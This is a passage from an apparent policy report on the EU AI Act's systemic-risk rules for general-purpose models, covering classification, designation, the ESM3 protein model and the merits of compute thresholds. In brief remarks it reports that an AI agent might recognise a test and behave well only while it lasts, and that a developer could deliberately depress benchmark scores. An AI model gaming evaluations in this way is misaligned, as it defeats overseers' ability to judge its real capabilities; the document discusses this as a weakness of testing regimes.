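Requiring notification before a model exists is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. Article 2(8), in AGORA's copy, excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes, so a model that is still a plan would seem to fall outside the law. But Article 52 expressly refers to requirements that a model has not met yet, and that wording would have little effect if providers could always wait until launch. The guidelines reduce the conflict by addressing developers who train a model intending to place it on the market. A laboratory that trained a huge model for its own research, and never offered it to anyone in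 the EU, would probably have nothing to notify.

If Alder does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine Alder for the omission. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the class can argue this in the notification. Under Article 52(2), it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

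A company's most promising argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. It might have used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turned out mediocre, or one that makes excellent videos but does little else. The company would have to supply benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them, for example extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use.

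The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance of succeeding than one with a model at 3.6 × 10^25. Because the standard rises as the best models improve, a provider whose model is just over the threshold should find the same argument easier to make each year.

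The duties continue to apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its objections and give it access to the file. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later, even after accepting the arguments.

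An ageing model may be harder to remove from the class than Hacker and colleagues' "moving target problem" suggests. The compute used to train a model never shrinks, so the presumption remains. Under Article 52, providers can contest the presumption "with" the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the best ones at that time. The article provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model based on Annex XIII, the Act's list of designation criteria. If a model entered the class because of its compute and fell behind two years later, its provider has no obvious procedure for getting it out.

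### Why planned safeguards are no way out

Alder might concede that its model is among the best but promise to make it safe, with a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents and a team that bans suspicious users. The Commission does not accept such measures, whether planned or already in place, as grounds for exemption. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, and Alder must keep assessing and reducing them, which the filter can help it do.

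If a good filter took the model out of the class, Alder would no longer have to test the filter, report serious incidents or protect the weights from theft. Nothing in the rules for the class would stop Alder from weakening the filter to please its customers. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model, so the Commission would be granting an exemption based on a promise. And a filter on Alder's servers has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone else is running.

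Under this rule, a company that spends heavily on safeguards is in the same legal class as one that spends nothing, which weakens one incentive to invest in them. The guidelines partly offset this by requiring measures in proportion to the systemic risks, so a company whose safeguards have proved effective might reasonably need to do less.

The right outcome is less clear if Alder removes virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. That is a precaution, but it also changes what the model can do. The Commission asks providers who contest a classification to describe how they selected their data, which suggests that it would treat the omission as evidence about capabilities. Alder would probably still lose its challenge, because a model trained without virology papers can match the best models at writing code and may be just as useful to someone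 planning a cyberattack.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

A disagreement about what Article 51 means underlies the rule on safeguards. Under the article, a model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if it meets "any" of the conditions, the first of which is high-impact capabilities. The Commission reads this literally to mean that a model with such capabilities is in the class, and that nobody has to show separately that it could cause large-scale harm.

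Hacker and colleagues disagree. They read the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, every leading model would be classed as systemically risky, including one that posed no such risk because its guardrails were nearly perfect. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which was drafted with some care, would also play no part in deciding who has duties.

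Recital 111 supports the Commission's position. It says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present them. On this view, lawmakers had already linked capability to risk so that regulators wouldn't have to prove the link for each model.

Article 52(2) gives Hacker and colleagues some support. It allows a provider to show that a model presents no systemic risks even though the model meets the requirement, which would be odd if capabilities alone decided the classification. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepts that a provider may argue that a model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, or that the model presents no systemic risks "for other reasons".

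The two sides differ mainly in their starting point. The Commission holds that a leading model is in the class until its provider proves otherwise, and that the provider owes the duties in the meantime. If Hacker and colleagues are right, a leading model without systemic risk was never in the class, and its provider never owed those duties. A provider that skipped its risk assessments and later faced a fine could use that as a defence. It would still have had to notify the Commission, because that duty depends only on the model's capabilities.

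The Commission has the stronger argument on the burden of proof. Article 52(2) treats a leading model without systemic risk as an exception that the provider must demonstrate, which would make little sense if the Commission had to prove the risk first. The example of near-perfect guardrails is also weak, for the same reasons that safeguards are a poor ground for exemption. But Hacker and colleagues are right that the definition must have some effect, and the Commission has not said which "other reasons" it would accept. Until it does, or the Court of Justice rules on the question, it will remain largely unclear which grounds qualify for the exception.

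### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also bring in a model that never comes near 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act's rules for models. In either case, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* sets out:

- the number of parameters;
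- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including special types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
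- its reach in the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model could do poorly on several criteria and still qualify. A model that passes the figure of 10,000 businesses is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

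A provider whose model is designated must meet the duties from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Designation could bring a mediocre model into the class if it runs in a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for "capabilities *or* an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, and two of the seven criteria concern reach. The Commission seems to read "or" literally, since its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the class as the "most advanced or most impactful" models.

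Article 3(65) is again the obstacle, because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which the owner of the messaging app could say its model lacks. The stricter reading of Article 51 that Hacker and colleagues defend would help the owner, even though they want the law to cover harmful models that are not at the frontier. On their reading, every model in the class must meet the full definition of systemic risk, so the Commission could not designate a weak model for its popularity alone. The Commission's reading might allow this, because a finding of equivalent impact would be enough.

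### ESM3, a model that works in proteins

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies a partial description of a protein, such as part of its amino acid sequence or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to test thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the same abilities could help someone design a biological weapon, and that the Commission should place the model in the systemic-risk class.

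They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement of the model's documentation, without experiments, and that the scheme combines obtaining materials and avoiding detection in a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

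Even if the danger is real, the Commission would have to establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model before applying Annex XIII, because it can place only general-purpose models in the systemic-risk class. Its own guidelines make this difficult. Their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give examples of models that are too narrow to count as general-purpose, such as one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems.

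Qureshi and colleagues reply that the Act is less restrictive than the guidelines. ESM3 has at least 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion that a recital of the Act treats as a sign of generality. It also performs several distinct tasks, such as generating new sequences, predicting a protein's structure and identifying its function, with little extra training for each. The guidelines also allow exceptions to their indicative test.

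The main question is whether a model that performs a wide range of tasks within one science counts as general-purpose. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind. But they may only have been thinking of a general model that can also read genetic code. That interpretation fits better with the rest of the Act, where the typical general-purpose model produces text, sound, images or video. The Commission also considers a chess program narrow, even though it can play every stage of the game.

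If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, designation would be easier to defend. The annex refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models, and it is among the leading ones. Its compute falls below the threshold, but that would not matter much, since designation exists for such models.

Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the compute for the smallest version of ESM3, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version. The usual estimate of compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the largest, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much nearer the published figure. This weakens their case, because the small version worries them most, as anybody can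 download it, yet it would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP in the test for general-purpose models. The largest version is available only through an API with safety filters.

ESM3's developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That probably wouldn't work, because some of the licences allow commercial use. The provider also has until August 2027 to comply if ESM3 was on the EU market before August 2025. By then, there may be many copies of the small version that no access rule can control.

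Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, and would combine it with changing the guidelines to cover models with a wide range of abilities in one field. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, or using other laws, such as export controls. Changing the guidelines first seems sounder, because the Commission can do that alone and a designation that contradicted its own published test would be easy to challenge in court.

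### Which models are in the class?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on contested classifications since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. No official list or designation decision had come to light by mid-October 2026, though one may exist.

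A model above 10^25 FLOP belongs to the class without any decision, so the class can have members even though there is no public list. Hacker and colleagues expect that many of the large language models on the market belong to it. But a company such as Cedar has no official place to check whether the model it builds on is one of them, and may have to rely on what Alder tells it.

*Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, because the service had declared enough users in the EU to meet that law's threshold. This decision applies to the service and does not determine whether the models behind it belong to the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

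The Commission has begun by requesting information from companies under the AI Act. It sent the requests in late August 2026 and was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law or that its model is in the systemic-risk class.

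## Whether training compute is a good stand-in for risk

The 10^25 threshold counts the arithmetic that went into a model. Lawmakers care about harm, which nobody can count in advance, so the threshold is useful only if a lot of compute tends to go with a lot of risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the idea at length for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Their case comes down to four premises:

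1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. A developer can calculate a model's compute before releasing it, and estimate it before training starts.
4. Only well-funded developers can afford to reach a high threshold.

If all this holds, a regulator can pick out the models worth examining early and cheaply, and leave small firms alone.

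### From compute to capability

The evidence that compute brings capability is a set of regularities called scaling laws. During training, developers track a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, roughly:

L ≈ L₀ + k × C^(−α)

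L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Steady progress therefore requires very large increases in compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

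Lower loss usually goes with better scores on useful tasks, but not always. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and further scaling reversed the trend on only some of those tasks. Other skills seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. A regulator could therefore know exactly how much compute went into training a model and still not know whether it can carry out a long cyberattack.

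Scaling laws also describe past models, and the pattern may not continue. Heim and Koessler accept this but expect any weakening to be gradual. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) rejects compute as the main test for AI agents but grants that it has predicted the performance of most language models well. Those models shared one basic architecture and differed mainly in size and amount of data.

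### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model could do more harm. The first is that people can misuse its abilities. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal as well as a security team. The second is that companies rely on better models more widely and for more important work, so a fault affects more people. The hospital, for example, would not have bought Cedar's app if Alder's model had been poor.

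People's greater reliance on better models may increase risk, but those models may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler admit in a footnote that there is no data to show which effect is larger. Their second premise is therefore better supported for misuse than for accidents.

Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well public institutions cope with an attack. So compute is a proxy for training loss, which is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and each step adds some error. As an invented example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8, which is high, and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

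The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reports her view that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Osogami reports that Hooker wants thresholds to change as data and training methods improve, and wants developers to test models for specific risks.

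Heim and Koessler reply that her critique lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which they think is to choose models for closer examination. But they also call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and, like her, want tests. They disagree with her about whether a crude proxy is good enough to decide whose models to test first.

### Early measurement and high cost

The case for compute as something to measure is stronger. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use. Knowing this early matters because some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, need to be in place during training. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given training method, using less compute produces a worse model, but a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score on purpose without making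 the model much less useful.

Outsiders could also check the training compute figure. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the data or the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves, so outside checks are still mostly hypothetical.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they called optimistic, and left out staff and experiments. Under the Commission's assumptions about the same chip, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million at that price. Some start-ups could afford this, but most university laboratories could not.

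A fixed compute threshold also reaches smaller companies over time, because computation is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost under $2 million after a little more than four years.

### The same capability for less compute

Better algorithms can also produce the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. The newer model would fall below the EU's threshold, although it could help a criminal just as much as the older one.

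This has less legal effect than it seems to, because the Act's standard rises as the best models improve. A model that belongs in the class falls below the threshold only when its developer becomes much more efficient than its rivals. The problem is more serious for public safety, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it, and more people can now afford to reproduce it.

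Some techniques save compute by building on existing models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate the savings from several of these techniques, but warn that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Fine-tuning was a possible loophole mainly in the United States, where the 2023 federal order did not make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward the threshold. The EU counts all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original.

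Distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, saves much more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related forms of reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A smaller model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP might then match one that would have taken 4 × 10^25 from scratch. They wanted regulators to account for the saving when calculating a model's total training compute, but the Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger model. This gap matters most when a rival trains the smaller model on answers from Alder's API, because Alder's duties don't extend to another company's model.

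In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. At the top of that range, a model that would otherwise need 4 × 10^25 FLOP could take 9.6 × 10^24. The guidelines now also count the compute used to train any weights that a developer starts from, but a developer that uses less compute overall will still have a lower total.

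### Reinforcement learning and computation during use

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. In the cases they knew of, it never took more than about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They thought that measuring compute again after every round of fine-tuning would be a burden for little gain. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise capabilities as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

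That advice is now outdated. Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. The EU's cumulative count includes the compute used for this training.

Including compute used after pre-training doesn't restore the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws that relate performance to pre-training compute, and they saw no empirical basis for applying those laws to a cumulative total. Suppose two models each took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but one developer spent a sixth of that on reinforcement learning and the other spent none. The models could have quite different abilities.

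A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation to produce each answer, known as inference compute. It might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce a hundred solutions and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24, well below the EU threshold, if it can use extra inference.

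Because of its cost, extra inference probably weakens the training-compute threshold more as a guide to misuse than as a guide to everyday faults. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 500 tokens. Using a thousand times more compute per answer takes 10^17 operations, which an H100 at half its peak speed performs in under three and a half minutes, for about ten cents. A criminal who needs a few good answers would hardly notice the cost, but the daily bill for an app that answers a million questions a day would rise from about $100 to $100,000.

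Regulators could count inference compute as well, but Osogami sees four difficulties. Researchers know less about how performance grows with inference than with training. Several people can run copies of the same agent at once, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. Results from one run can be stored and reused in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends. And an agent that keeps learning is being trained while it is used. A further difficulty is that nobody knows before a model's release how much inference users will pay for.

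Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very little risk, the limit could rise by one step. The proposal assumes that developers have already removed any action that is harmful by itself. It would regulate how Cedar or the hospital runs an agent, and would not help the Commission decide, before training begins, which developers to watch.

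### Harm that does not depend on compute

A specialised model can be dangerous even when trained with little compute, as Qureshi and colleagues argue about the protein model ESM3. Lowering the general threshold would be a poor remedy, because regulators would have to examine dozens of other models to reach one protein model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, count four notable models for 2023 above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. A separate threshold for biological models would be more precise, but regulators couldn't use scaling laws for language to set it.

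Other harms depend mostly on how a model is used. A recruitment tool can treat applicants unfairly whether its model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler agree, and say that bias in hiring, education and public services needs rules on the applications too. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model, however much compute it took to train.

The AI Act largely works this way, since most of its requirements don't depend on the 10^25 threshold. The objection still partly applies to the systemic-risk class itself, because the definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and compute predicts a model's risk of discrimination much less well than its ability to help with a cyberattack.

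### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". They argue that more burdensome duties should be triggered by more precise measures. Because compute is a crude measure, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should mainly have to notify the regulator and test the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a fuller assessment.

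A compute threshold can miss a frontier model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP or catch a mediocre one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. Missing the frontier model is the more serious mistake, because a dangerous model could then go without the evaluations that the Act requires for the class, unless the Commission hears of it. If the threshold catches a mediocre model, the company has to do some testing and argue its case with the Commission. This is a reason to set the threshold on the low side, provided that the duties are modest for models that turn out to pose little risk.

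Heim and Koessler think the AI Act mostly follows their advice, but it does so imperfectly. Under the Act, a provider above the compute threshold must reduce risks and maintain security as well as test its model, whereas their scheme would let a developer drop precautions that testing showed to be unnecessary. The Commission's promise that measures should be proportionate to the risks may have a similar effect, if the Commission applies it generously.

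### Where 10^25 came from

Lawmakers chose the figure during the 2023 negotiations, after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Only about one model exceeded it then, so it served mainly to mark the frontier. Recital 111 of the Act calls it an "initial threshold" and refers to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The recital doesn't derive the figure from an estimate of danger, and Osogami calls both 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary.

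The threshold soon stopped singling out the most advanced models. By the end of 2024, between 20 and 24 models were above it, according to counts that two papers (Pistillo and Villalobos; Kumar and Manning) took from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. By April 2025 there were about 30, and two had passed 10^26. A model could now exceed the threshold with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest, but it was still legally presumed to match the most advanced models.

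To see why the number grows, suppose Alder and four rivals each release one model a year, and each model uses four times as much compute as the same company's previous one.

| Company | Compute in year 0 | First year above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Rival A | 8 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Rival B | 3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Rival C | 1 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Rival D | 2 × 10^23 | 3 |

One new model crosses the threshold in year 0, followed by three, four and five in the next three years. Older models stay above it, so the total rises from one to four, eight and then thirteen. No company has caught up with Alder, and Rival D still uses only a hundredth of Alder's compute when it crosses the threshold. If the threshold had also risen fourfold each year, only four models would have exceeded it, all of them Alder's.

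Kumar and Manning's forecast uses a more realistic version of this reasoning. They project that the total compute available for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their central case. This is a weighted average of 3.4, estimated from an analysis of chips and data centres, and 6.3, observed in past training runs, with the first given three times the weight. They assume that 40% of the compute goes to models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% afterwards. They then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute.

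The table summarizes a thousand runs of the forecast with different assumptions. It gives the median number of models released by the end of each year and the range that covers 90% of the runs.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

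Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the predicted range. But they had also used that data to fit the method, which weakens the test. The database contains only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, the EU's class will be smaller than the totals, since some models never reach the European market and others may not be general-purpose. The upward trend is much more reliable than any single estimate.

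### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

American lawmakers and officials have preferred a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's. Some models had already reached the Act's threshold in 2023, but no known model had reached 10^26 by the end of 2024.

| Instrument | What it did with 10^26 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Required developers to report on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
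| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Covered models above 10^26 that also cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Imposed requirements on "controlled models" | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Requires transparency about safety from frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |

The executive order ended on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Its federal reporting threshold therefore no longer applies, but California's law still uses the same figure.

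Heim and Koessler's principle implies that stricter duties should have a higher compute threshold. The EU and the US did the opposite. The US executive order mostly required reports, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks at a tenth of the compute. The EU's low threshold made more sense when it covered only a handful of frontier companies than it does now that dozens of models exceed it.

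Pistillo and Villalobos explain that an earlier draft of SB 1047 accounted for better algorithms by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers with efficient algorithms could not have escaped the bill by using less compute. But someone would have had to judge what counted as equal performance, which would have made the rule less certain than a compute threshold alone. The final bill dropped the clause.

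Proposals for international treaties suggest widely different compute thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The lowest is a hundredth of the figure at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. The thresholds differ partly because the proposals have different aims, and some would restrict development itself, not just require companies to test their models.

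### Other ways to choose the models

One alternative to measuring compute is to test what a model can do, since capability is closer to harm. These tests need a model, so a developer can't use them before training to find out whether to expect extra duties. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the primary threshold for the same reason. Osogami points out that an agent might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

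A reassuring test result is also easier to interpret than a worrying one. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe with respect to biology if it can't answer hard questions about the subject, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts. Such a trial would be far too slow and expensive to run on every model, which is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to test first.

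The AI Office is trying to make tests more reliable. It has set up a consortium to develop evaluations of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. These evaluations could help the Commission examine models already in the class, and perhaps identify capable ones below the threshold, but they would not replace an early warning based on compute.

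Raman and colleagues also consider thresholds based on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Such thresholds would in principle measure what the law is meant to address, but estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters can be so wide that the range for a single model includes values both above and below the threshold.

The number of users would indicate a model's reach better than training compute does. A user threshold, which the EU's Digital Services Act already applies to large platforms, would cover the mediocre model inside a popular messaging app. But nobody knows the number of users before release, and if the weights are free to download, the developer may never know it. A user threshold would also leave out the powerful model that Alder licenses to forty laboratories.

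A spending threshold is easy to understand and protects small firms, but spending tracks compute too closely to correct the faults of a compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and $100 million in training costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices halve every 2.1 years, it buys about twice as many by 2026. The bill's effective compute threshold would therefore have risen as computing became cheaper. The bill would also have exempted a developer that reached frontier capability on a small budget.

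Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a method that is twice as efficient, each operation counts double. Effective compute would track capability more closely than a raw count of operations, but regulators would have to measure the efficiency of methods that developers keep secret.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, compared with dozens a year above 10^25 FLOP. The rule would also fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models.

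Under a relative rule, however, if one company completed a training run ten times larger than any before, its rivals' next models could drop out of the class even though they were no safer than their predecessors. Developers would also need an accurate figure for another company's largest run. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Absolute ability seems more important when the danger is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

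Using several measures together could cover more of these gaps, but the effect depends on how the law combines them. Requiring a model to meet every condition would cover fewer models and benefit small firms, while requiring only one would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests and user numbers to identify the most capable and most widely used models. Annex XIII already allows for both when the Commission designates a model. But Hacker and colleagues observe that only one of the annex's criteria concerns compute, while the presumption in Article 51 gives compute a decisive role.

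The most workable arrangement is probably to keep training compute as the early trigger and add other models after release based on their capability and reach. A provider whose model tests well below the frontier should be able to get an exemption quickly. The Act has most of these parts, but it has no benchmark that automatically brings a model under the systemic-risk rules, and its exemption is narrow.

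### Whether the EU will change the figure

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act gives no formula for automatic adjustment, so the Commission has to decide each time. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler thought a review might be needed as often as every couple of months.

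In early 2026 the Commission seemed to be preparing an update to the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one.

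The threshold appears to remain 10^25, since no delegated act changing it was known by late 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel first met in person on 23 November, but no published advice from the panel on the threshold was known either.

The threshold is hard to set partly because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms put more capability below 10^25, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings in more small companies and that experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society has learned to defend itself, neither of which is in a developer's compute records.

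*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, this would reduce the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But by the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed 10^26, slightly more than the original 77, so a single increase would gain the Commission about two years. The Commission would also have to find and designate any dangerous models between the two thresholds, which developers now have to report themselves.

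## How faults in a base model pass into the software built on it

A risk is systemic under the AI Act only if it can spread along the value chain. The case for regulating Alder therefore depends partly on the technical claim that faults in its model also appear in Birch's version, in Cedar's app and in whatever else other companies build. This is clearly true of some faults, but whether others spread depends on what the companies in between do. Sometimes a modified model also has a fault that the original did not.

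A fault can spread through the answers a product requests from the model, the model's training data, copied weights, text that one model writes to train another, or code that a model writes and a developer keeps. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and researchers' tests of commercial services, and very little concerns people harmed by a finished product.

### Using the model through an API

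Cedar's app gets its answers from Alder's servers, so a wrong answer reaches the nurse unless one of Cedar's own parts, such as the medicines database or the filter, catches it. If Alder replaces the model behind the name that Cedar's software calls, the app changes that day even though Cedar has changed nothing, and so does every other product that calls the same name.

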